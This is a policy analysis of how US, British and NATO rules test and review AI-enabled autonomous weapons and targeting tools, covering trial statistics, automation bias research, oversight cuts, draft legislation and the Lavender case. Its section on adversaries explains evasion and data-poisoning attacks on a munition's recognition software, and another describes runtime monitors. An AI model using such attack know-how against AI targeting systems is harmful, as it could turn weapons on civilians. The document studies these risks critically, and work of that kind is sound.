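|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The army must choose the number of permitted failures before testing starts. If it kept running test flights until the results looked good, the stated confidence would be wrong.

If a programme could run only 30 live attacks and all of them succeeded, the results would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9.5%. Good weapons can also fail the 299-trial test. A munition with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing it without a failure. Developers therefore need either a much better weapon or a longer test.

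Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends partly on how many munitions the army will use. In 5,000 attacks, that rate would mean about 50 attacks on wrong targets, and a 0.1% rate would mean about five.

The 299 trials also support a claim only about the weapon's average performance across the conditions tested. If 290 were in bright sunshine and nine at dusk, the army would know very little about how the weapon performs at dusk. To get the same assurance for every combination of four terrains, three kinds of weather, and day and night, it would need 299 trials for each of 24 combinations, or 7,176 in total.

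Simulation makes that many trials practical, because a computer can run thousands of simulated searches overnight. The Department of Defense expects testers to use it for rare and dangerous conditions. The value of the results depends on how closely the simulation matches reality. JSP 936 warns that AI can respond to different features of data than a person does (paragraph 163). A simulated desert that looks realistic to an engineer might lack the heat shimmer that causes the software to make mistakes, so testers still need live flights to check the simulation.

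CNAS (2025) cautions that the software's scores on technical measures may not correlate directly with the weapon's performance in operation. For example, the software could recognise tanks almost perfectly in still pictures but miss many of them in use because the munition's camera shakes in the wind.

### Why an enemy breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that together they resemble real use. Engineers can violate the first assumption by accident. Testing the software on 3,000 frames from one video of one tank is much closer to running one trial than 3,000, because an error in one frame will probably recur in the next. Flying 299 times over the same valley with the same tanks is better but has the same weakness.

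An enemy attacks the second assumption on purpose. Suppose the munition picks the wrong target in 0.1% of ordinary searches but in 60% of searches where someone has fixed a certain pattern of metal panels to farm vehicles. The testers never thought of the panels, and the munition passed all 2,995 trials. If the enemy discovers the trick and uses it in half of the areas where the munition searches, the failure rate becomes

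0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 30.05%.

The trial results were accurate for the conditions they covered, but the calculation failed because the enemy chose new conditions after the test to cause errors. Every munition with the same software would share the weakness, so the failures would happen together rather than at random through the war.

The directive partly addresses this by requiring confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The Department of Defense manual requires survivability and lethality tests to include methods such as evasion, where an attacker manipulates what the sensors receive, and data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data the software relies on. For example, a team of specialists working for the military could spend a month trying to trick the munition into attacking tractors.

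A team of specialists searching for weaknesses can find some that ordinary trials would miss, but its results don't give a failure rate. If a team with certain skills finds nothing in a month, a hostile state with captured munitions and a year might still find something. The results are more useful if reviewers ask what the team knew about the software and how much time it had.

The British rule on the operational design domain has a similar problem, because a team can list decoys and jamming among the conditions it tested, but not tricks that nobody has invented yet.

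### What a software update does to the evidence

Suppose the enemy starts to use inflatable tanks, and engineers retrain the munition's software on pictures of them. The army now has thousands of trials of the old version and none of the new one. Retraining can change the software's response to every picture, even those with no decoys in them. The Ministry of Defence warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which software loses an old ability while learning a new one. British teams must therefore test both the old and the new behaviour after an update (paragraph 172). They must also show that the AI still performs after a substantive change to the hardware it runs on, such as a new processor (176).

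Under the American rules, testers confirm that an update hasn't degraded "critical safety features" and look for new operating states. An operating state is what the weapon is doing, such as flying to the search area, searching, attacking or shutting down. Each new or revised state gets additional tests, as the director of operational test and evaluation decides. A change to how the weapon can move between states may require new operational testing of the whole system. An update that let the munition resume its search after abandoning an attack might fall under this rule.

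These detailed rules suit software written by programmers better than software trained on data. Retraining the tank recogniser adds no new operating states or paths between them, but it could change which vehicles the munition attacks. The Department of Defense's directive still requires "appropriate" testing of any change, so testers should examine the retrained software. They have to decide how much testing is enough.

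Engineers could replay recorded video from the earlier trials through the new version, which is quick and would reveal many of the abilities it had lost. However, a replay can't show where the munition would have flown next if its software had reacted differently. The recordings also lose value if developers keep adjusting the software until it handles them well, because they gradually become part of the training. The American manual's solution is to withhold the independent test data from developers and add to it over time.

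Engineers can also limit what an update affects. If separate software enforces the search area's boundary and the 30-minute limit, retraining the recogniser needn't invalidate the evidence that those safeguards work. The guidebook on autonomous systems lists this kind of isolation as a method, along with runtime assurance, which typically means adding a simpler program that monitors a complex one and intervenes if it exceeds set limits. Neither method helps much if the munition mistakes a school bus for a target inside the permitted area.

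The directive requires rapid reprogramming, which could lead to frequent updates and a great deal of testing. If the army retrained the software every month and wanted 299 new live trials each time, it would need 3,588 flights a year. It would almost certainly rely on replays and simulations instead, with a small number of flights.

A poorly tested correction is sometimes better than a known fault, such as a tendency to attack bulldozers. The army could also use only column mode during the tests, or return to an earlier version. The Department of Defense expects testers to support the ability to return to previous versions or safer modes, which gives commanders an alternative to keeping the fault or using the poorly tested correction.

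### Reliability and predictability

A weapon can be reliable without being predictable, and vice versa. Reliability is how often the weapon does what its designers intended. Predictability is whether its user can foresee what it will do, including when it is likely to go wrong.

Imagine two munitions, Amber and Blue. Amber attacks the wrong target in 10% of searches at dusk and never at other times. If a fifth of its searches are at dusk, its overall failure rate is 2%. Blue fails in 1% of searches, with no pattern that anyone can find. Blue is more reliable, but Amber gives the commander more control. A commander who understands Amber can avoid its mistakes by keeping it on the ground at dusk, while no similar precaution works for Blue.

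The criteria mostly measure reliability. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence states that a reliable system needn't have entirely predictable outputs if its behaviour "meets the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria" (paragraph 73). In describing autonomous systems, the ministry also accepts that individual actions may be unpredictable even when the overall activity is predictable. Blue could easily meet this standard. A British team would still have to ensure that operators understand the system, but operators who understood how Blue works in general still wouldn't know when it would fail.

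The American directive requires weapons to "function as anticipated", which is a little closer to predictability, though engineers rather than users could be the ones who anticipate the behaviour. The 2024 manual addresses predictability much more directly. It requires testers to evaluate how well the user can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when the system leaves its expected range of performance, and whether the user can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. This is the clearest official requirement to test predictability in either country's published rules, but the manual sets no score for it.

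Testers could measure predictability by showing soldiers a scene, asking what the munition will do and comparing the answers with what it does. But if the munition succeeds 99% of the time, a soldier who always predicts success will be right 99% of the time without understanding the weapon. The useful measure is the share of failures that soldiers predicted. A munition with a 1% failure rate would fail only about three times in 299 trials, though, which is far too few to estimate that share. Testers would have to add difficult scenes and report those results separately from the reliability figures.

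### The capacity to do the testing

This work needs skilled people, and organisations in Britain already report a shortage of AI specialists. The Ministry of Defence also warns that teams buying AI from outside may have to set up extra assurance capabilities to make up for gaps in suppliers' evidence (paragraph 198).

In the United States, testing depends heavily on the office of the director of operational test and evaluation, which oversees realistic trials. In May 2025, Secretary Hegseth ordered drastic cuts to the office. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that Hegseth considered many of the office's functions redundant and thought it slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Former senior defence officials accepted that the cuts might speed up fielding, but warned of losing independent oversight.

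Reports differ on the size of the cut. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the order would remove more than half the staff, while a news story on ArcaMax put the figure at 75%. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) put the loss at nearly 100 civilian posts. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a USNI News report of an 80% budget cut.

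The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), sent to Congress on 30 June, that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to Breaking Defense, GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". This is a particular risk with learned software, because its weaknesses may not show up in a routine trial and finding them takes specialist knowledge.

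Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active programmes in the Pentagon's "middle tier", a fast-track purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand this oversight. If the army bought the loitering munition by this route, its own testers would still have to run trials, but the independent office might not check their plans or results. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require the office to oversee such programmes.

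Testing can be faster without giving up oversight. In a separate report, GAO recommended involving testers in purchasing strategies, testing in repeated rounds, gathering regular input from users and using "digital twins", which are detailed computer models of real systems. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* quotes Jack Shanahan, founder of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, who also favours speed but warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

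Congress has partly resisted the cuts. A House-Senate spending agreement provided $336 million for Pentagon test activities, including the office, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, according to ArcaMax. In the agreement, lawmakers also expressed concern about the staff reductions, but in language that wasn't legally binding. The Pentagon's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Meanwhile, the Senate's draft defence bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against adaptive enemies.

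Terrill (2026) reported at the end of August, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, that the office had also removed all its public reports from its website. Its annual reports had given outsiders an independent account of how major weapons performed in trials.

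## Which elements of human control the reviews test

Trials can measure how often a munition picks the wrong vehicle. Establishing whether a person controls it is harder, because control has several parts and a person can have some without the others.

The table divides human control into nine elements and grades how firmly each text deals with them. The grades are for an AI-enabled autonomous weapon that must pass every check in the text.

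- **Trial:** the text requires people to show the element working in tests.
- **Paper:** somebody must analyse, document or approve the element, but nobody has to try it out.
- **Stated:** the text asks for the element but attaches no check to it.
- **Absent:** the text doesn't ask for the element.

| Element | US directive | UK's JSP 936 | Political Declaration | NATO's principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
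| The operator understands the system | Trial | Paper | Stated | Stated |
| The operator knows the target and its surroundings | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| A person selects the target | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| A person sets limits of time, area and target type | Trial | Trial | Stated | Stated |
| The operator can intervene | Paper | Paper | Stated | Stated |
| The operator has time to think | Stated, for supervised weapons only | Absent | Absent | Absent |
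| The operator is trained | Trial | Paper | Stated | Absent |
| Somebody can be held responsible | Paper | Paper | Stated | Stated |
| The system leaves a record | Paper | Paper | Stated | Stated |

### Grades that could be disputed

The American grades for understanding and training rest on one check, the demonstration before fielding that the weapon, its interface and its training allow appropriate human judgment. The check counts only toward these two rows of the table because understanding depends on the interface and the check explicitly covers training. Good judgment presumably involves all nine elements, but an exercise could satisfy the check without testing what operators know about the search area.

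British teams must involve users in testing, even after retraining the software, but this does not count as a "trial" for understanding because each team chooses its own acceptance criteria. A team could test whether soldiers can read the screen in bright sunlight and never test whether they know when the munition is likely to go wrong. The rule specifically about understanding, in paragraph 61, requires only an analysis of how much each group needs to know.

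Neither country does much to ensure that operators know about the target. The Department of Defense says its interface rules are meant to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets", but the rules cover the weapon's controls and status, not what is around the target. The Ministry of Defence requires the forces to monitor the operational environment (179), but the purpose is to keep the AI within the conditions its designers planned for. This rule would cover a sandstorm, but it might not cover a school bus that the software could recognise perfectly well.

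Both countries get a "trial" for limits, with reservations, because their testers must check those limits. The senior American officials review only the design. The British tests cover the operational design domain, which the designers set and which is much larger than the area a commander marks on a map for one afternoon.

The American grade for time to think is based on the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which must let operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This implies that operators have some time to act, but no check measures how much, and the definition doesn't cover weapons without a supervisor. An operator who has time to stop an engagement may still not have enough time to decide whether to stop it.

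The grades for records refer to documents about the system's design and data. None of the four texts requires a weapon to record why it chose a particular vehicle. If the row covered only records of attacks, all four would score "absent".

NATO is rated "stated" for understanding because the principle mentions checks at NATO or national level but doesn't oblige any particular body to carry one out. The certification standard that would have supplied a common check has not appeared.

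### Why the moment of attack gets the least attention

Only the two national texts attach real checks to human control, since the declaration and NATO's principles leave checking to governments. The American and British rules are strictest about things that people can arrange before a war, such as boundaries, interfaces and training courses. They are weakest about the attack itself: what the operator knows about the target, who selects it and how long there is to decide.

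Timing partly explains which elements of human control the reviews test, because officials approve a weapon before anyone knows where it will search. Boardman and McNeish, the British government scientists who described the NATO research group's method, reproduce a grid that divides human oversight into three layers (governance, people and organisations, and engineering) and three periods (before, during and after deployment). The reviews take place almost entirely before deployment. The grid's examples for the later periods include monitoring whether troops comply with the rules, recording who is accountable for the AI's effects, and analysing serious incidents.

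Steven Umbrello, a philosopher whom Boardman and McNeish cite, suggests that control through design is more stringent than control during use. An operator who can step in may not understand why the system is behaving as it does, whereas a designer can rule out some behaviour altogether. This is a good reason to check the design carefully, but an operator cannot learn from the design that, for example, a family has just driven into the search area.

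Governments deliberately did not require a person to select the target, because such a rule would ban autonomous weapons. The reviews also leave out how much time a person has to think, although testers could measure the seconds between an alert and the impact in a simulator, years before a war. The NATO research group's sample requirements include a blank for this figure. Governments may have left it out because a fixed minimum would rule out their fastest defensive weapons, but they could still have required each project to state the figure.

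### Whether operators use the judgment they are allowed

The American requirement to demonstrate human judgment is the strictest criterion in the table, because it calls for evidence about people as well as the machine. Suppose the army tests the loitering munition's search mode with 50 soldiers in a simulator. Each soldier supervises 20 attacks in an afternoon, five of them against the wrong vehicle. The soldiers cancel 90% of these mistaken attacks.

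If soldiers in a simulator caught the munition's mistakes, that would be good evidence that the interface gives people enough information and time to do so, but weaker evidence of what they will do in service. Soldiers in the simulator know they are being tested, and they see a mistake every few minutes. In war, the munition might be wrong once in 50 attacks, and its operator might be tired, frightened and used to it being right.

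Rare mistakes are harder to notice than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A trial in which a weapon makes many mistakes may therefore overstate the share that the same operators would catch in service.

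Automation bias makes the problem worse. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes an experiment fairly close to the munition operator's task. Participants briefly saw a series of aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to say from memory which kind one of them was. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their judgment in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

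The participants were students and online volunteers rather than soldiers, and nobody had trained them on the robot's weaknesses. They were also unsure of their own memory, which made it more reasonable to listen to advice. Still, the experiment shows that a person can have a free choice, an opinion and a warning about killing civilians without improving the decision.

The best-known cross-country study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), is now partly of historical interest. It reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft in pictures and could change their answers after seeing a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI. The experiment varied how competent the adviser was said to be and measured how often people switched.

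People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short course could make some of them trust AI more without improving their judgement.

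The study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it doesn't prove that a course would have this effect. The participants were also members of the public, and the experiment had ended by mid-2023, when far fewer people used AI regularly. The share of people at each point on the curve has probably changed a good deal since then.

A newer experiment addresses training more directly. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. Half the doctors got the ordinary recommendations, and the others got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.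 The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

The participants were professionals working in their own field, with more time per decision than most weapon operators would have. Even so, 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent the errors from doing harm. The sample was small and there was no untrained group, so the experiment can't show how much the training helped. An army that counted a similar course as proof of good judgment would be taking a risk.

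The effort needed to disagree with a system can also weaken human control. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people an image-labelling task with suggestions from an AI. Some had to correct any suggestion they flagged as wrong, while others only had to flag it. The extra work made people less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors. If a munition required its operator to type a reason for every cancelled attack, but none for letting one continue, the operator could likewise become more likely to let mistaken attacks proceed.

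Time and incentives don't seem to explain all of the effect either. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles and could ask an AI for help. The researchers secretly controlled whether the AI was right. In the first experiment, its correct answers raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with people who had no AI, and its wrong answers lowered accuracy by 15. Later experiments added time pressure, or payments and feedback for each answer, which changed people's scores but didn't eliminate the pattern.

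The same result shows why an official shouldn't simply tell operators to distrust the machine. Deferring to an AI that is usually right can improve decisions overall. For a weapon, the important figure is how often operators catch its mistakes. If a munition picks the wrong vehicle once in 50 attacks, it makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 attacks. With the same munition and interface, operators who catch 90% of those mistakes let two through, while those who catch half let ten through.

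A trial of whether operators *can* exercise judgment is still worth running, because a weapon that fails it gives them no chance at all.

### What a better trial would measure

The army could test the operators' behaviour more realistically by running long shifts with unannounced mistakes at roughly the rate expected in service. It would have to count the correct attacks the operators cancelled as well as the wrong ones, because someone who cancelled everything would catch every mistake.

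Such a trial would be large but not impossible. Suppose operators really catch about 80% of mistakes, and the army wants to estimate that figure to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of mistakes it needs is

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246.

At one mistake in 50 attacks, the operators would have to supervise about 12,300 simulated attacks, or 123 each for 100 soldiers. The army would need somewhat more in practice, because a careless soldier will repeat similar errors.

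Existing rules allow for this kind of evidence. The American fielding checks require monitoring that can detect changes in "use" that might contribute to failures, as well as changes in the environment and the data. If operators spent 12 seconds on each decision in their first week but two seconds by their tenth, and had stopped cancelling attacks, that would arguably be such a change in use. The Ministry of Defence calls it "essential" that training include unusual situations that stress the human and AI team and force it to fall back on other ways of working (129). Neither rule requires anyone to measure how often operators disagree with the machine.

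The demonstration also doesn't cover the weapons to which much of this evidence is most relevant. In column mode, the software may highlight a group of vehicles for the operator to approve, which is much closer to the tasks in these experiments than search mode, where the operator watches for a reason to cancel. But a weapon with only column mode doesn't go through the senior review.

### The Senate's attempt to define human judgment

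On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specifically. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and include a way to intervene or end an engagement. They would also need fail-safes that enable manual control, adequate monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would put the Pentagon's existing review process into law and set up a repository of incidents.

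This would change several grades in the table. The requirement to record target selection would be new, and would let investigators find out why a munition attacked a bulldozer. Every weapon the draft covers would need a means of intervention, whereas the directive requires the ability to stop every attack only in operator-supervised weapons. The listed features don't include a minimum time to decide or up-to-date knowledge of the target area. They also concern what a system makes possible, so a weapon could comply fully even if its operator never cancelled an attack.

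The draft largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Kelly's measure was intended to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told the journal that Congress was responding to a fear of legal and ethical exposure if autonomous systems killed civilians with no clear human decision-maker involved.

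The text on Coons's website (U.S. Senate, 2026) approaches the word "appropriate" differently, and would have the Pentagon sort autonomous weapons into two levels according to what happens if they fail. Level 1 is for weapons that would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 is for those that would pose a moderate to high risk. The sorting is simple to apply, but it would put nearly every weapon that fires explosives in Level 2, from a ship's missile defences to a drone over a town. The Arms Control Association's account of the committee draft doesn't mention the two levels.

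Senator Adam Schiff proposed a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which would set design and safety requirements for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. This would at least prevent operator approval from getting less scrutiny in the weapons that depend on it most.

The committee draft also contained firmer prohibitions. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the draft would essentially ban using AI or autonomous technology to launch nuclear weapons, to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, or to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The nuclear ban is much easier to interpret than the rule on lethal force, which depends on the word "appropriate".

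On 14 July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to move towards debating the bill, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but the motion needed 60 votes and failed. The bill's supporters tried another motion on 27 July, five days after the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212.

By 18 September, the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a single text. POGO (2026), which monitors government spending and accountability, explained that the Senate might enter those talks with only the committee's draft. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), to include robust safeguards in the final act. The provisions on human judgment don't bind the Pentagon until Congress enacts them, and it is unclear whether they survived the negotiations.

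### Whether a fixed checklist would mislead

Governments have a serious argument against using a list like the nine elements as a universal test. The right form of control depends on the situation, so a weapon could meet every element and still be dangerous, or lack several and be acceptable.

Tight limits on where and how long the munition searches, along with good knowledge of the area, can make up for the lack of a cancel button. One version of the munition might have a radio link, a trained operator and a cancel button, and search a town for two hours. Another might have no link and search an empty stretch of desert for five minutes, after a drone has watched the area all morning. The first would score better on intervention, but most people would probably prefer the army to use the second.

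Boardman and McNeish list several situations in which live supervision may be impossible or undesirable. An enemy can jam communications, a missile can arrive too fast for a person to react, and one operator may have too many systems to watch. Always requiring that an operator be able to intervene would cause problems in all of these cases. It could also encourage armies to add a supervisor in name only. Boardman and McNeish conclude that no single approach to human involvement will suit every military use of AI.

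The argument is strong against requiring the same answers for every weapon, but weaker against asking the same questions. For any weapon, an official can ask how many seconds the operator has to decide, how old the information about the target area may be and what share of mistakes operators catch in trials. The acceptable answers will differ between a ship's gun and the munition. With a missile defence gun, the operator might have no time to decide, and the developers would then have to show what compensates for that.

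Other safety rules ask the same questions in every case but set different standards for passing. Aircraft regulators ask how likely each fault is and how much harm it would do, and they allow minor faults to occur much more often than ones that could bring down the aircraft. The Pentagon, by using a fixed list of fourteen checks, has accepted that the same questions can apply to very different weapons, but it has mostly declined to attach figures to the answers.

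Vague standards also have drawbacks. The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, whose criticism Boardman and McNeish cite, considers meaningful human control a problematic basis for law and policy because the term is ambiguous and lacks a unifying theory. If "appropriate" has no written definition for a particular weapon, a military service that wants to buy the weapon can choose a definition that fits the test results.

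A reasonable compromise would be to ask the same questions about all weapons, set minimum answers for broad classes of them, and let officials depart from a minimum only if they give written reasons. For an offensive munition, the minimum might include limits on time and area, a named person responsible for each attack, and a figure from testing for how many mistakes operators catch. Some of these figures would have to stay secret.

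Even a secret figure would be useful inside the government. Suppose the file on search mode shows that operators caught 80% of mistakes over open desert, with 15 seconds' warning and video less than ten minutes old. If the army later wanted to use search mode over farmland with hour-old video, an official could see that the evidence no longer applied.

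## Whether reviews cover decision-support and target recommendation tools

The loitering munition's column mode is semi-autonomous because a person picks the column of vehicles, but that person may be choosing from a list that software drew up. Such software, called a decision-support system, finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to decide on but doesn't fire weapons itself. Armies have used it on a large scale in recent wars, and much of it doesn't have to pass the reviews that apply to autonomous weapons.

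### How software produces a list of targets

The best-known American tool, Maven, began with drone video. Analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching this video for tiny anomalies, Stanley (2026) recalled in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and engineers on the project thought software could search the video and alert an analyst when something appeared. The project's successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines many kinds of intelligence on a digital map.

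A tool of this sort works roughly as follows:

1. Software collects drone video, satellite pictures, intercepted signals and written reports, and gives each item a time and a place.
2. Recognition models mark objects that could be targets and give each one a confidence score.
3. The software links observations that seem to concern the same object, such as a parked truck and a radio signal from the same wood.
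4. It compares each object with a description of what the commander wants to attack, and with a list of sites that troops must not strike.
5. It ranks the remaining objects, for example by military importance and by how soon they are likely to move. Some tools also suggest a weapon.
6. A person looks at each entry and approves it, rejects it or asks for more information.

People also make choices before the last step, when they write target descriptions, update the list of forbidden sites and set the score an object needs to be recommended as a target.

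That cut-off strongly affects how much of the target list is wrong. Suppose a tool examines 20,000 vehicles, of which 200 are rocket launchers. With a strict cut-off, it finds 120 launchers and wrongly marks 20 other vehicles, so one entry in seven is wrong. With a looser cut-off, it finds 180 launchers but wrongly marks 400 other vehicles, so more than two-thirds of the list is wrong. The looser setting still misjudges only about 2% of the ordinary vehicles, so the software could look accurate in a test report. A commander who wants more targets can get them by lowering the cut-off, without retraining the software.

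These tools are attractive because they let a small staff do the work of a large one. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven in the army's XVIII Airborne Corps could match a targeting cell of roughly 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* suggests similar software for ammunition resupply and for the military's 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties. It predicts that the work will become faster while maintaining human judgment, but also describes new risks. The next tools may be faster still. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes one that relies on software agents.

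### Which texts apply

Coverage depends partly on whether the software is a separate tool or part of a weapon.

| Text | Separate tool that recommends targets | The same software built into a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Not covered, unless the tool counts as a weapon system | Covered; no senior review if an operator selects the targets |
| JSP 936 | Covered | Covered |
| Political Declaration | Covered | Covered |
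| NATO's principles | Covered | Covered |

A tool can be exempt from the American senior review in two ways. If software inside the munition highlights vehicles and the operator chooses among them, the munition is a semi-autonomous weapon, which is exempt from the senior review but still subject to the rest of the directive. If the tool is separate and isn't a weapon system, none of the directive applies, including its rules on testing, interfaces, legal review and human judgment. Moving the recognition software from the munition to a computer at headquarters could therefore reduce the scrutiny it gets, even if it recommended the same vehicles.

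The exclusion of decision-support tools is not clear-cut. The Department of Defense uses its general dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which has long included a weapon's related equipment, services and personnel. An official could argue that software sending coordinates to a rocket launcher is related equipment, while another could reply that the launcher works without it. The Pentagon isn't publicly known to have treated Maven as a weapon system under the directive.

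The word "selected" raises a similar difficulty. The Department of Defense glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group "for engagement", which is arguably what software does when it puts a building on a strike list. The directive presumably treats the operator's approval as the selection, but it doesn't set a minimum time for that approval or specify what the operator must know. If an officer approved 60 unrelated buildings with one click, it would be hard to call them a "specific target group", but if the officer approved them one at a time in two minutes, each would probably count as an individually selected target.

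The Pentagon's AI principles apply to its AI generally, including decision-support tools that are separate from a weapon, and its 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems may apply to these tools too. But senior officials don't have to decide whether the tools' users will be able to exercise enough judgment over the use of force.

British policy covers these tools more directly. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence includes object recognition in surveillance systems and AI in decision-support tools among its examples of what the policy covers (paragraph 11). The decision-support examples include software that develops courses of action and "mission tactics engines". Target recommendation isn't listed by name, but the list isn't meant to be complete.

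The ministry also recognises that because the output of software that only gives advice usually isn't physical, its mistakes may be more subtle and could mislead operators into poor decisions (37). Teams must clearly identify an in-scope system as AI-based (39), and the labelling rule for products made with AI would cover a target list. An officer who saw the label would at least know that the list needs checking. The ministry only recommends identifying other sources of information, which would help the officer check it.

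It is less clear how far up the ministry a targeting tool must go for approval. The rule on referring "AI in kinetic effects" to the ministry's AI policy team might not apply to a tool that only recommends targets, because the tool has no kinetic effect of its own, but a team could also reasonably read the phrase as covering it.

*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* notes that the Political Declaration's definition of AI includes machines "recognizing patterns". The definition therefore covers target recognition tools. The declaration's measures on automation bias and on senior oversight of high-consequence AI suit these tools well. NATO's principles also apply to them, but neither text provides a way to check compliance.

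### Whether the software is a "means or method of warfare"

Article 36 requires a legal review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A recommendation tool isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the duty to review it depends on whether it counts as a means or method of warfare, and the protocol doesn't define either term.

On the narrower view, a means of warfare has to deliver force, so a program that only advises would not count. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, defines the term in *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2016) as weapons, platforms and associated equipment that forces use directly to deliver force. A practical argument for this limit is that commanders also rely on maps, radios and weather forecasts when they attack, and lawyers could not review them all. The law also already requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify each target,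 whoever or whatever suggested it.

Justin McClelland, a British Army lawyer, took the broader view in *The Review of Weapons in Accordance with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* (2003). He argued that a system that analyses data about a target and proposes a solution needs review because it is an integral part of the targeting decision. His reasoning also deals fairly well with the objection about maps, since a map doesn't propose what to attack. Klaudia Klonowska's *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare* (2021) argues for reviewing AI in particular.

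States have differed on what counts as a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross collected several national definitions in its *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006). Australia's definition included "targeting devices", while one proposed by a Pentagon working group limited weapon systems to components that directly injure people or damage property. Both definitions are old, and their drafters probably did not have machine learning in mind.

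The word "method" in Article 36 may support a stronger argument for reviewing these tools than "means" does. According to the Red Cross guide, the article covers the ways forces will use weapons under their doctrine, tactics and operating procedures. An army that switched from finding its own targets to approving a machine's list would have changed its procedures, even if it dropped the same bombs. Lawyers would then examine how staff use the software, including how long they spend on each entry and how old their images may be. Few states publish their reviews, so it is hard to know whether any has accepted this argument.

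The dispute matters most for parties to the protocol, such as Britain and Australia. The United States and Israel, which have the best-known targeting tools, haven't joined it.

### Lavender

The fullest public account of software that recommends people as targets is Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. It relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described a system, called Lavender, that learned patterns from data about known militants and then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, the system had marked as many as 37,000 people.

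These officers said the army approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. One officer spent roughly 20 seconds on each name, mainly confirming that the person was a man. Another program signalled when a marked man had gone home, where the army often bombed him. Two of the officers also told Abraham that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

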